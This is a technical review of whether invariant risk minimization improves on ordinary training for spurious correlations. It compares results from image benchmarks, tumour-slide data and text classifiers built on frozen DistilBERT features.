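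ImageNet pretraining may have supplied the bird features, so the same paper also reports results for small networks trained without pretraining. In its Dominoes datasets, the top half of each image shows the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1 that is easy to learn. The bottom half shows the core feature, which is another digit, a garment, or a photograph of a car or truck. When the easy digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a retrained last layer could decode the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit matched in every training image, the original networks scored zero on the worst group, but a retrained last layer could still decode the second digit and the garment, though not the car or truck.

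So ERM can fail to learn an invariant feature when that feature is hard to learn and an easier one predicts the label perfectly in the training data. We would not expect IRM to do better in that case, because the correlation between the easier feature and the label would not vary between environments.

Reweighting also has limits on large networks. When shape and texture conflict in an image, an ImageNet ResNet-50 classifies by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images whose texture had been replaced. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%, so the last layer accounts for only part of the network's texture bias.

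### Whether robust training builds better features

Group DRO beats ERM by a wide margin when both keep their original last layers. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether its features are also better by retraining the last layer of networks trained with each method. On Waterbirds, retraining took ERM from 68.8% to 91.1% and group DRO from 90.6% to 90%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust method in the paper improved on ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. The best group DRO runs gained nothing from a new last layer, which suggests that their advantage came from their original one.

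IRM was not among those methods, but Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) included it in a similar comparison in *Freeze then Train*. They trained whole networks with ERM, IRM or group DRO, then retrained the last layer on data from the test environment. This is close to the measurement needed to show whether IRM discovers invariant features.

| Dataset | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
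| Waterbirds, worst group | 91.4 | 91.7 | – |
| PACS | 91.7 | 72.4 | 93.0 |
| Office-Home | 76.6 | 48.3 | 78.6 |
| VLCS | 83.3 | 64.4 | 83.5 |

(The Waterbirds row averages over six levels of label noise. The other three datasets are from DomainBed.)

IRM left the Waterbirds features about as good as ERM did. On the three DomainBed datasets it left them far worse, by 19 to 28 points, although group DRO, which also uses environment labels, did not make them worse. Ye and colleagues ran IRM with DomainBed's default settings, and a weaker penalty might have done less damage. Still, there is no sign in these results that IRM discovered new features, and on the DomainBed datasets the penalty seems to have made the network lose, or fail to learn, features it would have had under ERM.

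Pretraining and architecture had much larger effects than the training method. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random weights, retraining its last layer gave only 56%, compared with 94% when the same network was first pretrained on ImageNet with supervision. On CelebA the gap was small (86% compared with 88%). Stronger architectures with more pretraining did even better, reaching up to 97% on Waterbirds, and the networks with the highest ordinary accuracy generally had the most decodable core features.

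Waterbirds is a weak test of feature learning for the same reason. With a new last layer, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reaches 88.2% without fine-tuning on Waterbirds and 92.9% with it. ConvNext Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger dataset that includes many of the bird species, scores 94% before fine-tuning and 94.3% after. Satellite images and chest X-rays resemble ImageNet much less, and training on those tasks improved the features of every network tested.

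### IRM on the frozen features

If ERM's features are good and its classifier is poor, IRM might work best for fitting the classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried this on DomainBed without access to the test domain. They froze the ERM features and trained linear predictors on them with ERM, IRM and several other methods. IRM's penalty requires both a representation and a classifier, so they added an extra linear layer for IRM. Two linear layers still compute a linear function, so IRM could only select among the frozen features. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* later used the same design for text.

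Linear IRM beat linear ERM on five of the six domains of DomainNet, the largest of the four datasets tested; the exception was quick drawings. On clip art, linear IRM scored 60.9% and linear ERM 57.6%. When IRM trains the whole network, it usually does worse than ERM. The DomainBed results listed in *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023) show IRM at 47.5% on clip art and ERM at 58.1%. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) found no baseline method that consistently beat ERM on DomainBed, and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still reports IRM 16 points behind ERM on clip art.

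The table shows that paper's whole-network results alongside the linear results from Rosenfeld and colleagues, averaged over test domains. The two studies tuned their methods differently, so only comparisons within a study are reliable.

| Dataset | Whole network: ERM (%) | Whole network: IRM (%) | Linear: ERM (%) | Linear: IRM (%) | Linear: reweighted ERM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 41.6 | 30.6 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
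| Office-Home | 66.6 | 58.2 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| PACS | 83.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| VLCS | – | – | 77.9 | 77.6 | 78.1 |

The results in the last column undermine the case for invariance. Reweighted ERM has no penalty and only scales down the loss of large domains so that every domain counts equally, yet it matches IRM almost exactly, with 61.0% on clip art.

Ordinary ERM averages the loss over all the images in the pool, so large domains have more influence than small ones, and over half of DomainNet's images are photographs or quick drawings. IRMv1 sums the average loss of each environment, which gives every environment the same weight. With $\lambda=0$ it is therefore reweighted ERM, and it equals ordinary ERM only when the environments are the same size. Rosenfeld and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ and found that IRM's accuracy tended to fall as $\lambda$ increased. They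 attribute IRM's gain over ordinary ERM to the reweighting, and the results are hard to explain otherwise.

This result, which comes from real photographs, counts against the sufficiency claim. A linear classifier on the frozen features could score 10 to 15 points higher than the best existing methods, but training with the invariance penalty achieved none of that improvement. Having too few environments may be part of the reason. In the Gaussian model that the same three authors analysed in 2020, IRM needs more environments than there are spurious dimensions. Three of these datasets have three training domains each and DomainNet has five, while the representation has 2,048 dimensions.

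Another reason may be that few features in the raw representation have the same relation to the label in every domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the best linear classifier for each domain and compared the classifiers' directions. On VLCS, the average cosine similarity was between 0.20 and 0.44, depending on the test domain (1 would mean identical directions). IRM can handle these differences only by discarding features.

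Their own method, DARE, instead shifts and rescales each domain's features to have zero mean and identity covariance, and requires that a domain's mean have no effect on the predicted class. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' rescalings. The similarities on VLCS rose to between 0.59 and 0.72. Accuracy there did not improve, but on Office-Home, DARE averaged 69.2%, about three points above linear ERM. Its accuracy dropped when they removed the constraint on the means, so a different kind of invariance did help on these features.

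### The retraining data carry information of their own

One can object that last-layer retraining and IRM solve different problems. Retraining fits the new classifier to labelled images from the test domain, or to images balanced by group. IRM must use only the training environments to identify which features will stay predictive.

Earlier work had reported that last-layer retraining improved robustness even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in the training and held-out sets separately, from 0.05 to 1, while holding the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They concluded that the earlier methods had balanced their data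 indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the ERM network got wrong.

The same experiment supports the view that ERM features are good. A last layer retrained at a given ratio scored about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Features from badly unbalanced training were thus nearly as useful as features from balanced training, once the last layer was retrained on a balanced set.

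Given this objection, the test still measures what a representation contains, but it does not predict what IRM can reach. Kirichenko and colleagues leave it to future work to fit the linear classifier without balanced data, using only features that predict robustly across the training set, which is what IRM was meant to do. The test may also underestimate what a representation contains, because a linear classifier gives each class a single weight vector. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that this suits classes whose examples form one cluster but wastes information when they form several.

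### When ERM's features are too poor

Ye and colleagues raise a more damaging objection, which is that the favourable results depend on clean labels. In their model the label is a core signal plus noise of standard deviation $\eta_{core}$, and the spurious feature is the label plus noise of standard deviation $\eta_{spu}$. At test the spurious feature is noise alone. The best predictor in training gives the core feature a share

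$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{spu}^2}{\eta_{core}^2+\eta_{spu}^2}$$

of the weight and the spurious feature the rest.

Suppose the network has compressed the core and spurious features into a single feature in these proportions. If the spurious noise is twice the core noise, $\alpha$ is 0.8. A new last layer can restore the core signal by multiplying by 1.25, which gives the spurious noise a weight of 0.25 and makes the squared error 1.25 times the minimum. If the core noise is twice the spurious noise, $\alpha$ is 0.2. The layer must then multiply by 5, which gives the spurious noise a weight of 4 and makes the error five times the minimum, unless the layer restores only part of the core signal. Ye and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for two-layer linear networks with a narrow representation. A wide network can more easily keep the two features separate, so the theory may exaggerate the problem.

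Their experiments do show it, though. They flipped labels in Waterbirds, where the background disagrees with the label 5% of the time. With clean labels, fine-tuning with ERM before retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points compared with using the original ImageNet features. With 6% of labels flipped, fine-tuning already lowered worst-group accuracy, and with 10% flipped, it lowered it by 5.5 points.

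IRM did not prevent the loss. At 10% noise, retraining the last layer gave 87.6% on ERM's features and 87.9% on IRM's, while principal components of the original ImageNet features gave 93.1%. Both methods therefore degraded information that the pretrained features already contained. Ye and colleagues propose freezing some of those components before training the remaining features with ERM, which gave 92.4% with a quarter of the features frozen.

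Colored MNIST does not meet this condition, because a quarter of its labels disagree with shape and only 15% disagree with colour. That fits the earlier finding that IRMv1 did about ten points worse on frozen ERM features than on features built to be richer. Medical images are another doubtful case. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that retraining can help the worst group on these images but leaves the model susceptible to spurious features.

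Features can also be poor for reasons unrelated to spurious correlation. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained new networks to reproduce the representations of robust pretrained models such as CLIP. The copies did about as well as the originals on data from the training distribution, but on test sets based on ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between standard networks and the originals. The linear classifiers were trained only on data from that distribution, so they may account for part of the remaining gap.

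However, the same paper proves that training a two-layer ReLU network mixes background features into the neurons that detect core features, even when the core features predict the label perfectly and the background is unrelated to it. Accuracy then falls when the backgrounds change. An invariance penalty would probably not prevent this if the backgrounds had the same distribution in every training environment, because IRM would have no difference between environments to detect.

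## Tumour images and other real data with richer starting features

On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 came close to the oracle when given a richer set of features. Zhang et al. and Chen et al. repeated that experiment on real data, where nobody had designed the spurious feature and the invariant one could be hard to learn. Both used the same tumour images, and their results agree on the role of the penalty but differ on the value of Bonsai's features.

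### Tissue from five hospitals

The images come from the version of Camelyon17 that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prepared for *WILDS*, a benchmark of environment changes that occur in practice. This version contains about 450,000 small patches cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph-node tissue, ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to tell whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Researchers train networks on data from three of the hospitals, choose settings on the fourth and test on the fifth. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

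Each hospital stains and scans its tissue differently, and the test hospital's patches look the most distinctive. The standard network for this task starts from random weights, so the "earlier training" here is a warm-up on the task's own data rather than large-scale pretraining.

Scores vary greatly between runs that differ only in their random seed. Over ten seeds, ERM averaged 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital, where the standard deviation was 6.4 points. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many kinds of model on the same data. Models that scored 95% at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the test hospital. Many different rules evidently fit the training hospitals' data equally well, and the seed affects which one a network learns.

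How the patches were cut probably adds to the spread. They are 96 pixels wide and lie 32 pixels apart, so neighbours share two thirds of their area, and the test set comes from only ten slides. A network that handles one slide's stain badly can get thousands of patches wrong. If the 85,054 test patches were independent, sampling error in a score near 70% would be only about 0.2 points. Miller and colleagues imitated this repetition with ordinary photographs by building datasets from altered copies of a few originals. Repetition in the test set increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than repetition in the training set did.

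Koh and colleagues also trained IRM with each hospital as an environment. Its accuracy averaged 64.2%, six points below ERM. When they tuned the penalty weight on the fourth hospital, the smallest value they tried did best. The difference from ERM has a standard error of about three points, so it may be noise, but there is no sign that the penalty helped.

### Bonsai features with and without the penalty

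Zhang and colleagues used the same network with five seeds. They chose settings on either held-out patches from the training hospitals or patches from the fourth hospital. Neither method uses data from the test hospital, so these results avoid the main weakness of their Colored MNIST experiments. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Starting representation | ERM, tuned on training hospitals | IRMv1, tuned on training hospitals | ERM, tuned on fourth hospital | IRMv1, tuned on fourth hospital |
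|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, features may change | 66.6 (9.8) | 68.6 (6.8) | 70.2 (8.7) | 68.5 (6.2) |
| ERM, frozen | – | 69.6 (10.5) | – | 70.7 (10.0) |
| Bonsai, two rounds, features may change | 72.8 (3.2) | 71.6 (4.2) | 74.7 (4.3) | 75.3 (4.8) |
| Bonsai, two rounds, frozen | 78.2 (2.6) | 78.0 (2.1) | 78.6 (2.6) | 79.1 (2.1) |
| Bonsai, three rounds, frozen | 72.9 (5.3) | 72.7 (5.5) | 73.3 (5.3) | 75.5 (3.8) |

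On the tumour images, frozen two-round Bonsai features raise IRMv1 by about ten points compared with an ERM warm-up. They also raise plain ERM by 8 to 12 points, and the two methods finish within half a point of each other. The IRMv1 penalty contributes between −0.2 and +0.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points over five runs. It may help slightly, but nearly all of the gain must come from the features. On Colored MNIST, by contrast, the penalty was necessary even with Bonsai features.

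Zhang and colleagues were surprised that ERM gained so much. It gained partly because the discovery rounds found features that work better together. The networks from the first three rounds scored 66.6%, 73.2% and 61.8% on their own, and a classifier on the combined features from the first two scored higher than any of the three.

The third round lowered the scores. Its features were weak, and the final network had to fit them into a representation of the same size as before. We would expect selection to matter most here, since there are now poor features to discard. IRMv1's lead over ERM is indeed largest in this round, at 2.2 points, but the lead has a standard error of about three points and disappears when the settings are tuned on the training hospitals.

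Bonsai's distillation stage may also help for a reason that has little to do with rich features, since imitating two networks at once could average out some of the random variation of a single run. That might explain part of the fall in ERM's standard deviation from about 9 points to 2.6. Distilling two ordinary ERM networks in the same way would show how large this effect is. The quality of the distillation also matters. With stronger weight decay, the final network reproduced 93.9% of its teachers' labels on the training data instead of 99.7%, and ERM's score on its frozen features fell to 75.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.8.

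### A second laboratory finds no gain from Bonsai

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten seeds and got a different result for Bonsai. With ERM features, plain ERM scored 74.3% and IRMv1 75.7%. With Bonsai features, they scored 74.0% and 73.6%. Features from Chen and colleagues' own algorithm, FeAT, gave higher scores, 77.8% with ERM and 78.0% with IRMv1. Here, too, the IRMv1 penalty added almost nothing to the score of plain ERM on the same features.

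The training protocols differed considerably. Zhang and colleagues trained each discovery round for 10 epochs and the distillation stage for 20, with a learning rate of 0.001. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 and 5,000 steps per round. At their batch size of 32, that is about half a pass through the training patches, although they list the total for both rounds as roughly ten epochs. They kept distillation short because they found that longer distillation made Bonsai overfit. Bonsai's results were sensitive to the quality of distillation, so the short distillation may have lowered its score by several points.

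The shorter training did not hurt ERM, which scored about four points higher than in the first laboratory, and it may have helped. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) tested Fish, a method that rewards agreement between gradients from different environments. On Camelyon17, Fish worked best when it started from an ERM network that had not yet converged.

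Experiments on Colored MNIST suggest a reason. In *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much an ERM network's features differed from one another during training. After each measurement, they froze the features and fitted a new classifier with Krueger and colleagues' penalty on differences in loss. Feature diversity and OOD accuracy rose together early in training, then fell together. If ERM behaves similarly on tumour images, the briefly trained networks in the second laboratory may already have had some of the diversity that Bonsai restored in the first.

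Leng and colleagues also prove that FeAT can add nothing when the ERM network already fits the training data almost perfectly, because FeAT learns new features from that network's mistakes. They argue that Bonsai has the same weakness. This is probably not the main problem on Camelyon17, since ERM still misclassifies about 7% of held-out patches from the training hospitals. It could be serious where a spurious feature predicts nearly every training label. Leng and colleagues' own method trains several networks side by side, with a penalty for learning similar features.

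All these comparisons are noisy. FeAT features beat ERM features by 3.5 points under plain ERM and 2.3 under IRMv1, with standard errors of about 2.0 and 2.5. The evidence that richer features help on Camelyon17 therefore comes mostly from the first laboratory's larger difference.

### Five more datasets

Chen and colleagues extended the comparison to five other WILDS datasets:

- CivilComments contains online comments to classify as toxic or not. The score is the accuracy on the worst group, where groups depend on the label and on which demographic identity a comment mentions.
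- FMoW contains satellite images to classify by land use. The test images are from later years, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region.
- iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras, with new cameras at test. The score is macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones.
- Amazon contains product reviews from which to predict star ratings. The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.
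- RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from which to identify a genetic treatment, with new experimental batches at test.

The networks for the two text datasets start from DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, so their "ERM features" come partly from large-scale pretraining. All scores in the table are percentages, and higher is better.

| Dataset | ERM features: ERM | ERM features: IRMv1 | Bonsai: ERM | Bonsai: IRMv1 | FeAT: ERM | FeAT: IRMv1 |
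|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 74.3 (6.0) | 75.7 (7.4) | 74.0 (5.3) | 73.6 (6.2) | 77.8 (2.5) | 78.0 (3.1) |
| CivilComments | 55.5 (1.8) | 68.8 (1.0) | 63.3 (3.5) | 68.4 (2.0) | 68.1 (2.3) | 70.3 (1.1) |
| FMoW | 33.6 (1.0) | 33.5 (1.1) | 31.9 (0.5) | 32.5 (1.2) | 33.1 (0.8) | 34.0 (0.7) |
| iWildCam | 28.2 (0.8) | 28.8 (0.5) | 28.3 (1.1) | 27.6 (1.6) | 28.5 (0.7) | 29.7 (1.5) |
| Amazon | 51.1 (0.6) | 52.0 (0.0) | 48.6 (0.6) | 47.1 (0.6) | 52.9 (0.6) | 52.9 (0.6) |
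| RxRx1 | 30.2 (0.1) | 30.1 (0.1) | 24.2 (0.4) | 23.4 (0.4) | 30.7 (0.4) | 30.0 (0.2) |

On FMoW and Amazon, the penalty changes the score by less than a point with either ERM or FeAT features, and replacing ERM features with FeAT features changes it by at most 1.8 points. IRMv1 does better with FeAT features than with ERM features on five of the six datasets, but outside Camelyon17 and CivilComments the gain is at most one point.

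Bonsai features are sometimes worse than ERM's, by about six points on RxRx1 and three to five on Amazon. An algorithm designed to build richer features can therefore leave a network with less useful ones. (Bonsai needed so much memory that on RxRx1 and iWildCam Chen and colleagues had to train it with smaller batches.)

### CivilComments and the effect of sampling

CivilComments looks like the exception. Starting from the same ERM features, IRMv1 scores 13 points higher than ERM, far more than the noise. If the penalty were the cause, this gain would be the best evidence on real data that the penalty selects good features.

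Koh and colleagues had found a similar jump and traced it to sampling. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and comments that mention some identities are rarer still. Their version of IRM drew equally from four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Black identity. It scored 66.3%, compared with 56.0% for ERM. The same sampling without the penalty scored 66.2%, and balancing only toxic against non-toxic comments scored 69.2%. Tuning had again selected the smallest penalty weight for IRM.

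The same explanation probably applies to the later result. Chen and colleagues tested IRMv1 alongside three other methods that use environment labels, and on ERM features all four scored between 68.8% and 69.5%. Four different objectives would be unlikely to agree so closely if each produced its own gain. Chen and colleagues grouped the comments by demographics and toxicity for sampling, but they reported no run with balanced groups and no penalty. Reweighting without a penalty had also matched IRM on DomainNet.

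FeAT's result is also consistent with this. FeAT features score 68.1% under plain ERM without group labels, and many of the misclassified comments that FeAT emphasises probably come from the underrepresented groups.

### What a linear layer can read from the same features

Chen and colleagues also retrained the last layer on each set of features to measure what the features contained. For Camelyon17, they pooled the training and test data, split the pool at random, and fitted a logistic regression on one part. The regression reached 95.1% accuracy on ERM features, compared with the 75.7% that IRMv1 had reached when starting from them.

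The retrained layer suggests that the information needed on Camelyon17 was linearly decodable from ERM's features and that IRMv1 failed to select it. Zhang and colleagues had concluded that these features were not rich enough, because IRMv1 scored only about 70% with them frozen. If the decodable features are also invariant, this is a counterexample to the sufficiency claim from real images, with no artificial spurious feature.

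Richer features hardly change the retrained layer's score, which is 95.2% with Bonsai and 95.3% with FeAT. On the other four datasets with such a measurement, FeAT gains at most 1.6 points over ERM. So these algorithms seem to add little information that a linear layer could not already extract. Where they help, they may mainly make the useful features easier for a classifier to learn to use from the training environments alone.

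The objection to the DomainBed version of this test also applies here. The layer may rely on features that work only in the test hospital, which supplies about 22% of the pooled patches. IRM could never identify such features, so missing them should not count against it. The random split makes this worse because it can put a patch in the fitting data and its overlapping neighbour in the evaluation data. The layer may then score higher because it has already seen almost the same tissue.

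In a stricter experiment, Koh and colleagues moved one whole slide from the test hospital into the training data and tested on the other nine. ERM's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, and it would probably rise further with more than one slide. Still, 82.9% is much closer than 95.1% to the best IRMv1 result of 79.1%, so a large part of the 20-point gap could come from access to the test hospital and its slides.

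Some of the gap probably does reflect poor selection, though. Miller and colleagues found networks that reached about 95% accuracy at the test hospital without training on any of its patches, so rules that carry over to this hospital can be learned from the other three. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) trained many linear classifiers on the features of each of several Camelyon17 networks, using a method that encourages the classifiers to differ. Some were more accurate than ERM's classifiers at the test hospital but less accurate at the training hospitals, so selecting by training-hospital accuracy would reject them. An invariance penalty is meant to favour classifiers that lose accuracy in the training environments but gain it in new ones, as it does on Colored MNIST, but IRMv1's scores on frozen ERM features were no better than ERM's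 usual range.

FMoW and CivilComments offer a cleaner comparison because Chen and colleagues fitted the layer on the validation set, not on test data. FMoW's validation images date from 2013 to 2015 and its test images from 2016 onwards, so the layer saw no images from the test years during fitting. It still reached 42.0% on ERM features, compared with 33.5% for IRMv1. On CivilComments, the layer reached 77.3% and IRMv1 reached 68.8%. The layer did have labelled data that IRMv1 lacked, and on FMoW those data were closer in time to the test set. But these 8.5-point gaps are harder to attribute to features that work only on the test data.

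However, last-layer retraining is not a reliable upper bound. On Amazon and iWildCam, the retrained layer scored 48.0% and 23.2% on ERM features, several points below IRMv1, even though it had access to test data. The original fitting procedure had failed to converge on these datasets, and its replacement may not have found the best classifier either.

Fitting the last layer on the fourth hospital and testing it on the fifth could settle much of the dispute over Camelyon17. A score near 95% would mean that ERM's features already supported a rule that works across hospitals, and that IRMv1 failed to learn it. A score below 80% would mean that most of the retrained layer's advantage came from being trained on data from the test hospital.

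## Text classifiers on a frozen language model

Nobody controlled how the hospitals differed in the tumour images or knew which features were invariant. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026), Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues ran a more controlled test on text. They created most of the spurious features and trained the classifiers on features from a frozen language model.

The features come from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that stays frozen. It computes a vector of 768 numbers for each word or word fragment, and the average of these vectors represents the text. ERM and IRMv1 each train a single linear layer on this average, so IRMv1 can only select among the features that pretraining supplied. The two training environments are the same size, so any gain over ERM must come from the penalty rather than from reweighting the environments, which explained IRM's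 advantage on frozen image features.

### Three ways to create a shortcut

The tasks are to classify Amazon book reviews as helpful or unhelpful, AG News articles by topic (four classes), and IMDB plot descriptions as thriller or romance. Grunenwald and colleagues used three methods to give each dataset a shortcut, meaning a spurious feature that is easy to use.

- **Created by the label.** They change 20% of the training labels at random, then insert a word before every "the", "of" and similar word. On Amazon the inserted word is "moon" for one class and "sun" for the other. It matches the label in 70% of the texts in one environment, 90% in the other and none at test, so this is close to a text version of Colored MNIST.
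- **Created by a hidden common cause.** A hidden variable equals the true class in half of the examples and is a random class in the rest. Where it differs from the true class, it often overrides the label (with probability 80% on Amazon and AG News, and 50% on IMDB). The inserted word follows the hidden variable, with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other. At test the word always contradicts the hidden variable.
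- **Created by selection.** They insert nothing and only choose which texts to keep. On IMDB, long romances and short thrillers make up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other, and the test set contains only short romances and long thrillers. The shortcut on AG News is also length, and on Amazon it is the star rating.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds. "In distribution" means validation data in which the shortcut still works.

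| Shortcut created by | Dataset | In distribution: ERM | In distribution: IRMv1 | OOD: ERM | OOD: IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label | AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label | IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Hidden cause | Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Hidden cause | AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Hidden cause | IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
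| Selection | Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection | AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRMv1 beats ERM out of distribution in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but does 2.2 to 11.7 points worse in distribution. This is strong evidence that the penalty can select useful features from a general-purpose representation. The conditions were favourable, though, because each task had one designed shortcut and two environments that differed in its strength. In theory, two environments should be enough in that situation.

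The gain from IRM depends heavily on how badly ERM does. It is smallest on IMDB with a hidden cause, where the construction implies that the inserted word matches the training label about 87% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. The true genre matches the label 87.5% of the time, so the word was less useful to ERM. On Amazon, the word matches the label 94% and 86% of the time, the true class matches it only 80% of the time, and ERM did worse.

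IRMv1 didn't completely remove the classifier's reliance on the shortcut words "moon" and "sun". On Amazon, IRMv1's accuracy falls from 75.8% with the words intact to 67.2% with them reversed. A classifier that ignored the words would do about as well in both cases.

Label noise also affects whether IRMv1 beats ERM. In the runs that Grunenwald and colleagues used to choose the penalty weight, ERM scored 80.7% on AG News with clean labels and a shortcut created from the labels, ahead of IRMv1's 73.3% at the default weight. With 25% of the labels changed, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRMv1 scored 80.5%. IRMv1's advantage there depends on the noise making the text a poor enough predictor that ERM relies on the shortcut instead.

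The same tuning runs cast doubt on the hidden-cause results. Grunenwald and colleagues write that every version of IRM outperformed ERM, but in their own figures ERM is ahead in all 12 combinations of dataset and noise level with a hidden cause. On Amazon with clean labels, ERM scored 78.4% and the best IRMv1 run 75.3%. These runs differ from the main experiment in using one seed and averaging over two shortcut strengths, but those differences hardly seem enough to reverse the result. IRM's gains for the other two kinds of shortcut look more secure. Tuning on OOD accuracy favours IRMv1, but most of those gains are far larger than the accuracy differences between the four weights tried (50, 75, 100 and 125).

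### How different the environments must be

Grunenwald and colleagues varied how much the shortcut's strength differed between environments while keeping its average strength constant. For shortcuts created by the label or by selection, the average was 85%, so a gap of 0.20 meant that the shortcut matched the label 75% of the time in one environment and 95% in the other. With no gap, IRMv1 behaves like ERM. With a small gap, it often began to rely less on the shortcut, and its OOD accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

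One reason is that IRMv1 needs a larger penalty weight, $\lambda$, when the gap is smaller. In an idealised task, the text reveals the true class perfectly, 20% of the labels are wrong, and the shortcut matches the label 85% of the time on average. The slope of ERM's rule in each environment is then proportional to the gap, and IRMv1 penalises the square of that slope, so halving the gap divides the penalty by four. The rule that uses only the text has a lower IRMv1 objective than ERM's rule once $\lambda$ passes about 22 at a gap of 0.20, 90 at a gap of 0.10 and 2,200 at a gap of 0.02. At the default $\lambda$ of 100, IRMv1 could therefore do poorly at small gaps simply because the penalty weight was too low.

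Grunenwald and colleagues describe no warm-up, and their penalty is far lighter than in the original Colored MNIST experiment. In the two-weight network analysed earlier, a penalty weight of 100 also worked when the network's weights started at zero. DistilBERT's features are much messier than that network's two clean signals, but the result fits the idea that when the features are already decodable, a warm-up mainly compensates for too heavy a penalty.

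### Gender and profession in biographies

For a more natural shortcut than inserted words, Grunenwald and colleagues used gender in Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Each task pairs a mostly male profession with a mostly female one. The classifier never receives gender as a separate input, but names and pronouns reveal it. The share of people who have the typical gender for their profession is 99% in one training environment, 80% in the other, and zero at test. A quarter of the training labels are deliberately wrong, to make the classifier more likely to rely on gender.

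Grunenwald and colleagues chose ten pairs of professions, five close together in DistilBERT's representation and five far apart, as measured by the angle between the professions' average vectors. Averaged over the ten pairs, ERM scored 43.4% and IRMv1 scored 78.8%.

| Professions | Distance | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney, paralegal | close | 8.4 | 47.1 |
| Professor, psychologist | close | 22.5 | 79.6 |
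| Chiropractor, psychologist | close | 33.9 | 77.4 |
| Chiropractor, nurse | close | 41.9 | 73.6 |
| Physician, nurse | close | 35.0 | 83.6 |
| DJ, nurse | far | 47.1 | 91.7 |
| Rapper, psychologist | far | 39.8 | 79.4 |
| DJ, paralegal | far | 74.9 | 81.5 |
| Rapper, paralegal | far | 77.3 | 86.9 |
| Rapper, nurse | far | 52.7 | 87.0 |

IRMv1 averaged 72.3% on the close pairs and 85.3% on the distant ones. This gap might mean that IRMv1 is limited by how well DistilBERT encodes the difference between two professions. If so, attorney and paralegal, the closest pair, would be the clearest case.

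Establishing this requires knowing how well a linear layer could do on the same features without the gender shortcut, which Grunenwald and colleagues do not report. If a classifier trained on gender-balanced biographies also scored about 50% on attorneys and paralegals, the features would explain the failure, whereas a score of 80% would mean that IRMv1 had failed to select features that were there.

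IRMv1's 47.1% accuracy suggests that weak features are not the whole explanation. A classifier that used neither gender nor any information about the professions would score about 50%. IRMv1 scored slightly but consistently lower, so it was probably still using gender. The penalty weight was 1,000 in this experiment, so the outputs may also have shrunk towards zero, which accuracy alone would not show.

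The remaining pairs support the idea only moderately. Without attorney and paralegal, the close pairs average 78.6%, which halves the gap between them and the other pairs. Physician and nurse are a close pair, yet IRMv1 did better on them than on two of the distant pairs. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that the distance between average vectors doesn't measure how much biographies vary within a profession or how easily gender can be read from them.

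### Actor names in film reviews

The last experiment classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using an actor's name as the shortcut. In 5% of the reviews, the name of Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler replaces one already mentioned. Freeman's name goes with positive reviews and Sandler's with negative ones, always in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. DistilBERT has no pretrained association between "moon" and unhelpful reviews, but it may already associate a famous actor with a certain kind of film.

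Grunenwald and colleagues tested each review three ways, unchanged, with the matching name, and with the misleading name. ERM's accuracy fell by 18.6 points on average when they put in the misleading name.

| Method | Pooled test accuracy (%) | Loss from misleading name, average | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 18.6 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda=10$ | 74.5 | 14.6 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
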